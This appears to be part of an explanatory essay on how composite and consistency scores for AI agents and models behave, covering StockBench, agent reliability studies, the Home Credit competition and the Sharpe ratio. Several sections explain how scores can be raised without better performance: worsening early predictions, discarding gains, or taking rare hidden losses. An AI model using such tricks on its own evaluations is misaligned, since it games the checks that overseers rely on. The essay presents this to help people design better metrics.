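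In published rankings, a component's influence can differ greatly from its stated weight. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20 percent but only 9 percent of the total influence, while employers' opinions had a stated weight of 10 percent and about 24 percent of the influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11 percent and income 33 percent, but their influence was almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.84. The index's four components were so strongly correlated that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

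Negative correlations between criteria have the opposite effect. The Sustainable Society Index, which ranks countries, gave equal weight to two components, the sustainable use of resources and "Sustainable World". If all countries had scored the same on resource use, about two thirds of the variation in the index would have disappeared, compared with less than a tenth for Sustainable World. Countries that did well on one component often did badly on another, so their scores partly cancelled out. A composite of gain and safety could behave similarly if agents gain more by taking greater risks.

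Changing the weights cannot always give each component of an index its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do so for five indices built as weighted averages. For four of them, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so a country would lose points for doing better on that component.

They suggest reporting influence alongside the weights, leaving conflicting components separate, or using a rule based on pairwise comparisons. In the simplest such rule, each component counts as a vote for the agent that does better on it, and the component's weight is the size of the vote. With one vote each for total gain, drawdown and standard deviation, A beats B by two votes to one. The margin on each component, such as the size of B's drawdown or gain, makes no difference. This stops one extreme result from dominating, but it discards information, and with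 three or more agents the results can form a cycle in which each agent beats one and loses to another.

Low influence is not always a defect. If every agent in a test has a drawdown of 0, drawdown has no influence on that ranking, but its weight still determines the penalty for any later agent with a drawdown above 0. Influence depends on which agents are being compared, whereas the exchange rate between criteria applies to any agent if the scale is fixed.

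How much the weights matter also depends on how much the rankings differ from one component to another. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index under five methods of choosing weights. Finland is first under all five, while Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth. South Korea is fifth with equal weights but second when experts set the weights by comparing the indicators in pairs, because the experts raise the combined weight of technology exports and university enrolment in technical subjects from 25 to 46 percent.

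### StockBench as a worked case

StockBench, the trading test that ranked Kimi-K2 first, is a good case for examining these problems because anyone can recalculate the ranking from its results table. Each morning for 82 trading days, Chen and colleagues gave a language model the opening prices, its holdings and up to five recent news articles for each of the twenty stocks. The model chose some stocks to examine more closely, received figures such as their price-to-earnings ratios and dividend yields, and decided whether to increase, reduce or hold each position. If its decisions required more money than it had, it had to revise them.

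Chen and colleagues included a passive baseline that divided the money equally among the twenty stocks and held them to the end. There were no trading costs. Newer models have since replaced the 2025 models they tested, but this does not affect what the table shows about the formula.

The paper's formula for the composite is:

[z(return) − z(maximum drawdown) + z(Sortino ratio)]/3

The paper defines maximum drawdown as a negative change in value, such as −11.2 percent, and reports it that way. A shallower drawdown therefore has a higher z-score, and subtracting that score rewards deep drawdowns. The minus sign would be right if drawdown were a positive number. As printed, the formula ranks Qwen3-235B-Think first, Kimi-K2 fifth, and Qwen3-235B-Ins, which had the smallest drawdown, ninth. The published ranking puts Qwen3-235B-Ins second, so Chen and colleagues evidently rewarded shallow drawdowns,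 and the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

The table shows the top seven models in the published ranking. The last three columns give their ranks when shallow drawdowns count in a model's favour. These ranks are calculated from the paper's rounded results for all 14 entrants, including the baseline.

| Model | Return (%) | Drawdown (%) | Sortino ratio | Published place | Equal weights | Return doubled | Drawdown doubled |
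|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9 | −11.8 | 0.0420 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Ins | 2.4 | −11.2 | 0.0299 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.3 | −13.7 | 0.0295 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 2.5 | −14.9 | 0.0309 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| OpenAI-O3 | 1.9 | −13.2 | 0.0267 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 2.1 | −13.5 | 0.0255 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 2.2 | −14.2 | 0.0245 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

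Correcting the sign does not fully reproduce the published ranking. With equal weights, Qwen3-235B-Think comes sixth instead of fourth, and the passive baseline falls from twelfth to thirteenth, behind GPT-OSS-120B. Rounding is too small to explain the difference for Qwen3-235B-Think. Giving drawdown about 40 percent of the weight of each of the other two components does reproduce the published order of all 14 entrants. Chen and colleagues may not have used such a weight, however, because calculating the z-scores differently, for instance from individual runs, might have had a similar effect.

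On the project's website, Chen, Yao and colleagues give a third description, saying that they ranked the models by the "mean of all three metrics", without mentioning z-scores. A plain mean of the figures would put Qwen3-235B-Ins first. The Sortino ratio would also have almost no effect on the ranking, because the ratios differ by at most 0.05, while the returns differ by up to 5.3 points. The website shows the same order as the paper, so its description is probably just imprecise.

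If z-scores are weighted equally and the Sortino ratio is left aside, an extra percentage point of drawdown lowers a model's score by the same amount as losing 1.4 points of return. That rate comes from the standard deviations of the 14 entrants' results, 1.47 points for return and 1.05 for drawdown, rather than from a deliberate choice. Without GPT-OSS-20B, which came last with a return of −2.8 percent, the returns would be less spread out and the rate would be 1.0.

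### Return counts twice

The numerator of the Sortino ratio is a return. If a model earns more on its good days and loses the same on its bad days, both its return and its Sortino ratio go up. Across the 14 entrants, the correlation between return and Sortino ratio is 0.90, or 0.80 without GPT-OSS-20B, which is last on both.

For StockBench, the linear form of Paruolo and colleagues' measure gives the Sortino ratio an influence of 0.88, return 0.78 and drawdown 0.53, although all three have equal weights. The composite therefore depends more on profit than its apparent split of one third profit and two thirds risk suggests.

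The OECD handbook warns against treating every correlation as double counting, because two correlated indicators can measure different things. The Sortino ratio adds information here, since Kimi-K2 and OpenAI-O3 both earned 1.9 percent but Kimi-K2's ratio was much higher. To keep that information without counting return again, an evaluator could replace the ratio with its denominator, the deviation calculated from losses.

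The choice of weights affects which model ranks first. Kimi-K2 earned less than Qwen3-235B-Ins and had a deeper drawdown, so it leads only because of its Sortino ratio. If return and drawdown have equal weights, the Sortino ratio needs about 30 percent of the total weight to keep Kimi-K2 ahead, and it has 33 percent. Without the Sortino ratio, Qwen3-235B-Ins would win clearly.

Kimi-K2's composite score is also only 0.06 higher than Qwen3-235B-Ins's, a small lead compared with the noise. The standard error of Kimi-K2's average return over three runs is about 1 percentage point, and a change of that size alone would shift its composite by about 0.2.

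None of the three components measures whether a model gets similar results when someone runs it again. Drawdown and the Sortino ratio measure only how smooth the path was within each run. Someone who runs a model once with real money needs to know about both kinds of consistency. The variance in returns between runs was more than six times as high for Kimi-K2 as for Qwen3-235B-Ins. If the standard deviation between runs were a fourth component with equal weight, Qwen3-235B-Ins would come first.

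Rankings also depend on the test period. Chen and colleagues compared the models' returns in a falling market, from January to April 2025, and a rising one, from May to August. GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place in the falling market to first in the rising one. Every model did worse than the passive baseline when the market fell and better than the baseline when it rose. Changing the weights would not correct for testing agents in only one kind of market.

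### The case for a single number

The best argument for a composite score is that choosing which agent to deploy requires a ranking. Someone who can deploy only one has to choose between A and B, with or without a formula. Choosing A means treating each penalty as worth at least 0.077 points of gain. If the evaluator writes that figure down, other people can dispute it and apply it consistently to the next pair of agents. Otherwise, the choice still implies a weight, but that weight may change from one decision to the next without anyone noticing.

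Opponents can reply that separate measures often narrow the choice without any weights. In StockBench, Qwen3-235B-Ins had a higher return, a shallower drawdown and a better Sortino ratio than 11 of the other 13 entrants, so no weighted sum with positive weights could put any of those 11 first. Only Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Think remain, and Qwen3-235B-Think beats Qwen3-235B-Ins only if drawdown counts for almost nothing. The user then mainly has to decide whether Kimi-K2's better Sortino ratio makes up for a return half a point lower and a drawdown 0.6 points deeper. That is easier to think about than a composite of 1.42 against 1.37.

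This works for picking a winner from a short list, but not for ranking hundreds of agents or for an automated system that must choose on its own. There, the weights are easier to defend if they come from actual costs. For example, B's backer needs a reserve of 6 to survive its drawdown, while A's backer needs none. If the only harm from a drawdown is the cost of holding the reserve, B's extra point of gain is worth it as long as that cost is less than about 17 percent of the reserve over the ten periods. This calculation relies on B's past drawdowns, and the next one may be larger, but people who disagree with the weights can at least argue about the price of a reserve instead of the importance of safety.

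One method avoids disputes over weights by giving each entrant the weights that maximize its score. The OECD handbook calls this the benefit-of-the-doubt approach and notes that no country can then complain that different weights would have given it a higher score. But the method often produces ties at the top. On the Technology Achievement Index, for example, Finland, the United States and Sweden all get the maximum score.

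The handbook's more general advice is to vary the weights and other choices and report the range of ranks each entrant receives. In the three recalculated StockBench rankings, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Ins are always the top two, but their order changes. Qwen3-235B-Think, which had the highest return, ranges from sixth to eighth. On this evidence the two leaders are tied, although the ranges reflect only the choice of weights, not differences between runs.

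## How consistent are current AI agents on these measures?

Current AI agents often fail at tasks they have solved before, and their consistency has improved much less than their average success rate. The broadest evidence comes from Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

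Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested it with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed at random 20 percent of the time. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and GPT-4o checked its actions for rule violations. The researchers used these results to calculate twelve metrics in four dimensions, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

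| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost the same | Outcomes vary for all models. Agents choose similar actions but in a different order. Costs vary widely on GAIA. |
| Robustness | How much of the normal success rate remains when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded | Most models cope well with faults and new formats. Many are still sensitive to rewording. |
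| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and the Brier score, which covers both | Confidence matches the average success rate better than it used to. On GAIA it is no better at indicating which tasks will fail. |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | Newer models break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation. |

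The overall score is the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The predictability component uses only the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome. Within consistency, outcomes, actions and costs count equally, so the consistency of outcomes across repeated attempts makes up only one ninth of the overall score.

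Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because rare disasters would barely change it. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, much like a drawdown limit that excludes an agent regardless of its gains. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that causes the most severe harm in 1 percent of tasks and none in the rest therefore scores 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those disasters would lower it by only 0.0025.

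Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by the software company causaLens, gives yearly gains on GAIA of about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from an earlier version of the study with 14 models, before the researchers corrected their description of outcome consistency. The comparison also somewhat favours accuracy, because many models already score close to 1 for coping with faults and new formats and have little room to improve there.

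### Why an agent that always fails gets a perfect score

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Each task's score equals 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single attempt and 0.25 is the largest value that variance can take. The table compares outcome consistency with pass^5, the probability that five attempts in a row succeed.

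| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time gets 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 10 percent of the time.

The Princeton group designed the measure this way to separate consistency from ability. Agent C, which always solves the same half of the tasks, scores 1, and agent D, which solves each task half the time, scores 0. C's failures are easier to manage, because its developer can fix them or keep the agent away from those tasks. The paper's example of inconsistency is an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five. Customers with identical requests would get different answers, which could damage the airline's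 reputation or expose it to legal claims.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from that level.

A reader therefore has to look at the success rate beside both the consistency score and the overall reliability score. An agent could solve only one of GAIA's 165 tasks and still have an overall reliability of 1. This happens if it solves that task every time, even with faulty tools and reworded instructions, always takes the same steps at the same cost, and is fully confident about that task and not at all about the others.

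Consistency can also fall while an agent improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. This may explain part of the slow progress on GAIA, although outcome consistency's weight of one ninth limits its effect on the overall score. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts, but smaller models could also be more consistent because they fail more regularly.

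Measuring consistency from five attempts per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50 percent chance of succeeding on every task should score 0, but its expected score from five attempts is 0.2, because some tasks will by chance turn out the same way four or five times.

### Agents that operate a computer

Since pass^k is 0 for an agent that always fails, it is a safer measure for comparing agents of different ability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that click and type to complete desktop computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. In ten attempts at each task, GPT-5 with the Agent S3 scaffold solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once, but only about 36 percent every time. For roughly four tasks in ten, then, a user who saw the agent succeed once could not count on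 it to succeed again.

They also ran three models three times each and examined what made the results vary. The last three columns give the percentage of tasks that each model solved on all three attempts.

| Model | Average success rate | Normal conditions | Cosmetic changes to the screen | Clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 55.7 | 67.3 |
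| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 38.2 |

GPT-5 solved 57.6 percent of tasks on average, and solved 45.4 percent three times in a row. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, the second figure would have been only 19 percent, so much of the variation lies between tasks, as with agent C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became significantly less reliable after cosmetic changes to the screen that had no bearing on the task. GPT-5 also became less reliable, but its drop was not statistically significant.

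Vague instructions accounted for some of the inconsistency, because an agent could reasonably interpret them in several ways, not all of which the grading program accepted. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the program checked, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved on all three attempts rose by 12 percentage points. Ordinary users have no grading program to consult, so they would probably gain less by writing more carefully. The result still suggests that a low benchmark score can partly reflect ambiguity in the tasks.

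Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words gave mixed results. The experiment set the temperature to 0 and used software that prevents other requests on the same server from affecting the output. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a small Qwen model. None became fully consistent. OpenCUA still solved 25.9 percent of tasks on average but only 18.0 percent in all three attempts, presumably because small differences in how the computer responded led it to take different actions.

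Learning from earlier attempts helped some models. After two rounds in which the researchers turned previous attempts into a written plan, GPT-5 solved 65.1 percent of tasks on all three attempts, up from 57.6 percent with clarified instructions alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse at first, then almost returned to its starting point. The plans relied on accurate information about which attempts had succeeded, and agents in real use often won't have that information.

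### Newer models that repeat the same mistake

The most recent results include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks modelled on industrial quality-improvement projects. Each project has several stages, and a check at one stage determines whether the next analysis is valid. For example, if a measuring instrument is unreliable, the agent should not analyse its measurements. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent makes every such decision correctly.

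Depending on the model, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 23 to 37 percent of tasks, and in all three attempts on 10 to 29 percent. The table shows five of the models, and its last column shows values calculated from these results with the Princeton group's formula.

| Model | Solved three times | Solved once or twice | Never solved | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 4 | 65 | 0.96 |
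| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 5 | 69 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 12 | 63 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19 | 17 | 61 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 10 | 12 | 75 | 0.89 |

GPT-6 Astra got the same result on all three attempts for 93 of the 97 tasks, but it failed 65 of those. Qwen3.8-Flash was as consistent as GPT-5.6 Sol by this measure, although it solved fewer than half as many tasks on all three attempts. It was also more consistent than GLM-5.3-Flash, which solved nearly twice as many.

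Most of the failures occurred when the models needed to stop or change course. Peng and colleagues made different versions of the same project, so that a check passed in some and failed in others. The models correctly continued in 92 percent of cases where the check passed, but correctly stopped or changed course in only 19 percent of cases where it failed. In one task, a factory's inspectors still disagreed about which circuit boards were defective after the factory rewrote its criteria. All 13 models calculated the inspectors' level of agreement correctly, then analysed the rejection records anyway.

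In a follow-up experiment on 32 tasks, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision after only 21 percent of failed checks. Its decisions differed between the three attempts on only 4 percent of tasks, so it was usually making the same mistake each time. Peng and colleagues then told it that a justified early stop would count as completing the task. It then made the right decision after 70 percent of failed checks, but the share of tasks with differing decisions tripled to 12 percent. Choosing between the two instructions by consistency alone would therefore have favored the original, which led to far more invalid analyses. With the new instruction, Astra also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy after passed checks fell from 81 to 70 percent.

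The success rates depend on a strict scoring rule, under which an agent that runs an invalid analysis fails even if its report warns the reader not to rely on the result. When experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the models, they judged that the agent had responded correctly to a failed check in about 50 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent under the automatic scoring. The agents' conclusions were therefore often better than the benchmark's scores suggest.

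### Steady trading scores without adaptation

Consistency across different conditions can be misleading too. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models trade cryptocurrencies in four versions of the same historical price data. The first was clean, the second added random noise, the third added misleading trends and false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range, and the fourth contained false signals aimed at common trading strategies. The composite score weighted total return at 35 percent, the Sharpe ratio at 30 percent, the share of winning trades at 20 percent and a penalty for maximum drawdown at 15 percent.

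Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 in all four versions, and their scores on clean and manipulated prices differed by less than one point. A program that never trades would get equally steady scores. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models followed a fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying once and holding. Counting each model's trades would test this more directly. One of the seven, Grok 4.1 Fast, came second in the overall benchmark, which also includes options trading and financial questions, so the problem was not visible in its overall score. When another of the seven, Qwen3-32B, was allowed to reason at length before answering, its score for retrieving financial information rose by 26 points, but its trading score rose by only 0.3.

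An agent can trade actively and still score steadily. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 scored about 47, and their scores varied by less than 2.5 points across the four versions. Yuan and colleagues believe that these models traded actively and that the false signals did not affect them. The three models can be told apart from the seven passive ones by their scores, but barely by how much those scores varied.

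Gemma3-27B had the highest trading score, 51.7, but also varied the most, scoring 62.7 with clean prices and 34.2 with noisy ones. Its lead may be partly luck, since the trading section has only six tasks. But even its worst score was slightly higher than any of the seven passive models' scores. If the benchmark subtracted the gap between each model's best and worst conditions from its score, Gemma3-27B would fall to about 23, below the passive models, which would stay at about 32.

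## How can a consistency score rise without better performance?

An agent can often reduce a penalty for uneven results by making its good results worse. Under such a penalty in TraderBench, Gemma3-27B could raise its score from about 23 to 34.2 by trading as badly on all four versions of the price data as it did on the noisy one. Entrants in a machine-learning competition found a similar trick in 2024.

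### The Home Credit competition

Home Credit, a consumer lender, wanted models that could predict which borrowers would default and that would stay accurate over time. It ran a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, and gave entrants loan records labelled by week. *Predicting Loan Default* (Medina and Kong, 2024), a slide deck from a team that took part, reports that about 3 percent of the borrowers defaulted.

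The organisers measured accuracy separately for each week with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random borrower who repaid. They then fitted a straight line to the weekly values and calculated

Score = mean weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × s

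Here a is the slope of the line, and s is the standard deviation of the residuals, which are the distances between the weekly values and the line. The middle term is zero if accuracy holds steady or improves, and negative if it declines. The last term penalises irregular ups and downs.

The data science publisher Coggle数据科学 (2024) described the flaw that February in *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论*. Entrants could deliberately worsen their predictions for the first half of the test period so that accuracy no longer seemed to decline. They could do this easily by shuffling some of a week's predictions, which lowers the Gini because it depends only on how a model ranks the borrowers.

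Suppose a model's Gini falls by 0.001 a week, from 0.65 in week 0 to 0.55 in week 100. The mean is 0.60 and the penalty for the slope of −0.001 is 0.088, so the score is 0.60 − 0.088 = 0.512. If the entrant worsens the predictions so that every week has a Gini of 0.55, the mean drops by 0.05 but the penalty disappears. The score rises to 0.55, although the lender gets worse predictions in every week but the last.

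Lowering every week's Gini to the final value raises the score if the decline is short enough, however steep it is. If the Gini falls in a straight line by D over T weeks, its mean is D/2 above its final level and the penalty is 88D/T. Levelling down reduces the mean by D/2 and removes the penalty, so the score rises when 88D/T is greater than D/2, or when T is less than 176.

Spoiling only the early weeks removes the downward slope with a smaller loss in the mean, because every week affects the mean equally but the weeks farthest from the middle affect the slope most. In the example, lowering the Gini by 0.081 in each of the first 30 weeks is enough to remove the slope, and the other 71 weeks keep their original predictions. The mean falls by 0.024, and the jump after the thirtieth week adds a penalty of 0.011 for irregularity, which leaves a score of 0.565.

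A gain of this size would have mattered. Medina and Kong's best model had an AUC of 0.778 on their own test data, which corresponds to a Gini of 0.557, and a stability score of 0.521. The two penalties together cost it roughly 0.036. (The figure is approximate because a Gini calculated from all the loans together can differ from the mean of the weekly values.)

### What the organisers tried

The organisers responded by changing the test data. Coggle数据科学 reported that they wanted it to be closer to real lending, where a model sees only past results and past predictions. They expected the work to take two weeks, extended the competition, and warned that they probably could not rescore earlier submissions.

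Hiding future data from entrants makes the trick riskier, but they still have a reason to try it. An entrant who expects accuracy to decline can still spoil the early predictions if they can tell from the data which weeks are early. If accuracy would have held steady, spoiling them lowers the mean and gains the entrant nothing.

The organisers also considered new formulas, including several from participants. They wanted a formula that was easy to interpret, related to the existing score, not tailored to this competition's data, and on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the proposals applied to the example.

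| Formula | Declining from 0.65 to 0.55 | Levelled to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.512 | 0.55 |
| Mean − 0.90 × standard deviation | 0.574 | 0.55 |
| Mean − 1.97 × standard deviation | 0.543 | 0.55 |
| Slope penalty shared between the whole period and seven shorter stretches | 0.522 | 0.55 |
| Mean only | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Levelling no longer raises the score when the standard deviation has a weight of 0.90, but it does when the weight is 1.97. The standard deviation of a straight decline by D is about D/√12, so levelling raises the score whenever the weight is above √3, or about 1.73, however long the decline lasts. Sharing the slope penalty among several lines only shortens the period over which levelling raises the score, from 176 weeks to 156.

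Even the 0.90 formula leaves a small incentive to cheat, since an entrant who lowers the best 25 weeks to 0.625 gains 0.0005. The formula also penalizes improvement as much as decline, so a model whose Gini rises from 0.55 to 0.65 also scores 0.574. The original formula would have given it the full 0.60.

The proposal behind the 1.97 row had a worse flaw, at least in the code that Coggle数据科学 printed. The code subtracts a further 0.035, takes the absolute value of the result, and then applies a root that does not affect the ranking. A model with a Gini of 0.6 every week gets 0.565 before the root. If the entrant reverses all the model's predictions, so that the most likely defaulters appear safest, the Gini becomes −0.6 and the result rises to 0.635. Another proposal measured how far the Gini had fallen below its earlier peak, but the printed code adds this amount instead of subtracting it,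 so a decline raises the score.

Only two of the six proposals gave entrants no reason to lower any week's Gini. One was the plain mean, which ignores stability. The other takes the logarithm of each four-week average and raises it to the 69th power, so the worst four-week period determines almost the entire score. In the example, that score is less than a trillionth away from zero, which makes it hard to interpret.

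It is unclear how the dispute ended, which formula decided the final ranking, or whether the trick still worked on the new test data. Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, an entrant's account begun in March, describes a new metric as still in preparation. Medina and Kong's slides, dated 26 April, still give the original formula, which suggests that the organisers may have kept it and relied on the new data. CLIST, a contest-tracking website, gives 28 May 2024 as the end date and mentions only a "custom metric". The competition is still used as a benchmark. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) tests credit models on it with what the paper calls an official stability metric.

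### Throwing gains away

The original Home Credit score is not monotone, so it can rise when one result gets worse and the others stay the same. Such a score can rank a policy above one that dominates it, that is, one that does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

For example, an agent gains 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 9. If the score is the mean minus 0.2 times the variance, the agent scores 0.2. An agent that always takes 1 has no variance and scores 1, even though it never gains more than the first agent and sometimes gains 10 less. An agent gets the highest score, 1.14, by keeping about 3.8 of each gain of 11 and throwing away the rest.

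The Sharpe ratio has the same flaw. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (Zhitlukhin, 2018) shows this with a strategy whose returns are normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 1. If the investor discards the part of any return above 1, the mean falls to 0.60, but the standard deviation falls slightly more, to 0.58, so the ratio rises to 1.03.

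A penalty for variability avoids this problem if its weight is small enough. Lowering the best of n results reduces the mean by 1/n of the change and the standard deviation by at most √(n − 1)/n of the change. The mean minus w times the standard deviation is therefore guaranteed not to rise when a result falls only if w is at most 1/√(n − 1). This limit is one third for ten periods and 0.1 for the 101 weekly values in the Home Credit example, well below the proposed weight of 0.90.

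The composite for agents A and B passes this test. It subtracts the standard deviation from the total, which is ten times the mean, so it would pass with a weight on the standard deviation as high as 3.3, and it uses a weight of 1. The drawdown penalty also passes. The maximum drawdown is the largest net loss over any unbroken stretch of periods, so a worse result in any period cannot reduce it.

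| Component | Can a worse result improve it? |
|---|---|
| Total, mean or worst result | No |
| Conditional value at risk | No |
| Maximum drawdown of a running total | No |
| pass^k | No |
| Standard deviation or interquartile range | Yes, if the agent lowers its best results |
| Slope of a declining record | Yes, if the agent lowers its early results |
| Outcome consistency across attempts | Yes, if the agent always fails tasks it used to solve occasionally |

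The designer of a composite can check it the same way, by lowering each result in a few sample records and recalculating the score. The last three components in the table can still be part of a monotone composite if a component that rewards good results outweighs them.

Zhitlukhin repairs the Sharpe ratio by replacing it with the highest ratio the investor could reach by discarding part of the returns. This monotone Sharpe ratio already includes any benefit from discarding, so nobody gains by actually doing it. For a return X with a positive mean and some chance of a loss, measured relative to the risk-free rate, the monotone ratio S follows from

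1/(1 + S²) = the smallest possible value of E[max(0, 1 − cX)²] over all numbers c

where E stands for the average over all outcomes. In the normal example, the best plan is to discard returns above about 1.48, and the monotone ratio is 1.08.

The repaired ratio works poorly for agents that seldom lose. Any strategy that never loses and sometimes gains has an infinite ratio, so agent A would tie with an agent that gained 0.01 in one period and nothing in the others. Zhitlukhin also assumes the distribution of future returns is known, but an evaluator has only a sample of past results.

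### Hidden losses

Monotonicity does not protect against an agent whose worst outcome has not happened yet. For example, a bet that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 150 otherwise loses 0.51 per period on average. The probability that it gains in each of 50 periods is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, and its record then shows a total of 50 with no drawdown and a standard deviation of 0. An agent that reliably gains 0.8 per period has an equally steady record but a total of 40, so the composite for A and B would rank the losing bet first in about 60 percent of such tests.

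The bet also wins 99 percent of the time, so it would score very well on the share of winning trades, a component of TraderBench's composite.

A longer test helps only if the person placing the bet doesn't adapt to it. Someone who knows the test's length can choose a loss rare enough that it probably won't occur during the test. The bet in the example has a 5 percent chance of going 300 periods without a loss, but a bet that loses 1,500 with probability 0.001 has almost the same average loss per period and a 74 percent chance of doing so.

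Financial markets offer many such bets. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Like an insurer, someone who sells put options that pay out only in a crash collects a small, steady income in normal times and takes a large loss when a crash comes.

An investor can also raise a Sharpe ratio by selling options, which requires no skill at predicting prices. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so the seller gives up any gain above that price in return for cash now. Selling calls limits the best results, and selling puts adds rare bad ones. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives rules for combining options to reach the highest expected Sharpe ratio.

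An evaluator who sees only the returns can't distinguish a hidden risk from skill until the loss occurs. Inspecting the agent's holdings lets the evaluator calculate how much they would lose if prices fell by half. For agents that do other kinds of work, the equivalent is to create the rare situation deliberately instead of waiting for it.

### Smoothing the reported results

People who report results can also make them look steadier without changing what the agent earns. Suppose a fund's true monthly returns alternate between 6 and −4 percent. If the fund reports the average of the current and previous months' returns, it reports 1 percent every month. The reported standard deviation falls from 5 percentage points to 0 and the drawdown disappears, while the average return stays at 1 percent.

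Real returns are less regular, so smoothing removes only part of their variation. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, modelled the reported return as a weighted average of the latest true return and earlier ones. With two earlier months, it is

reported return = θ₀ × this month + θ₁ × last month + θ₂ × the month before

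where the three weights add up to 1. If the true returns are independent, smoothing multiplies the standard deviation by √(θ₀² + θ₁² + θ₂²). With equal weights of one third, that factor is 0.58, so the Sharpe ratio rises by 73 percent.

Smoothing can happen without dishonesty. Getmansky and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is that funds hold rarely traded assets. Without a current market price, a manager has to estimate an asset's value, and an estimate based partly on old prices moves more slowly than the true value. According to Institutional Investor's *Is your hedge fund manager too smooth?*, it at first looked "fishy" to Lo that some managers could report gains month after month.

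Smoothing is detectable because each true return affects several reported ones, which makes successive months resemble each other. Statisticians call this serial correlation. With equal weights over three months, the correlation between one reported month and the next is 0.67, even if the true returns are unrelated. Getmansky and colleagues used serial correlation to estimate the weights for 908 hedge funds and to calculate a Sharpe ratio adjusted for smoothing. The amount of smoothing varied considerably between types of fund.

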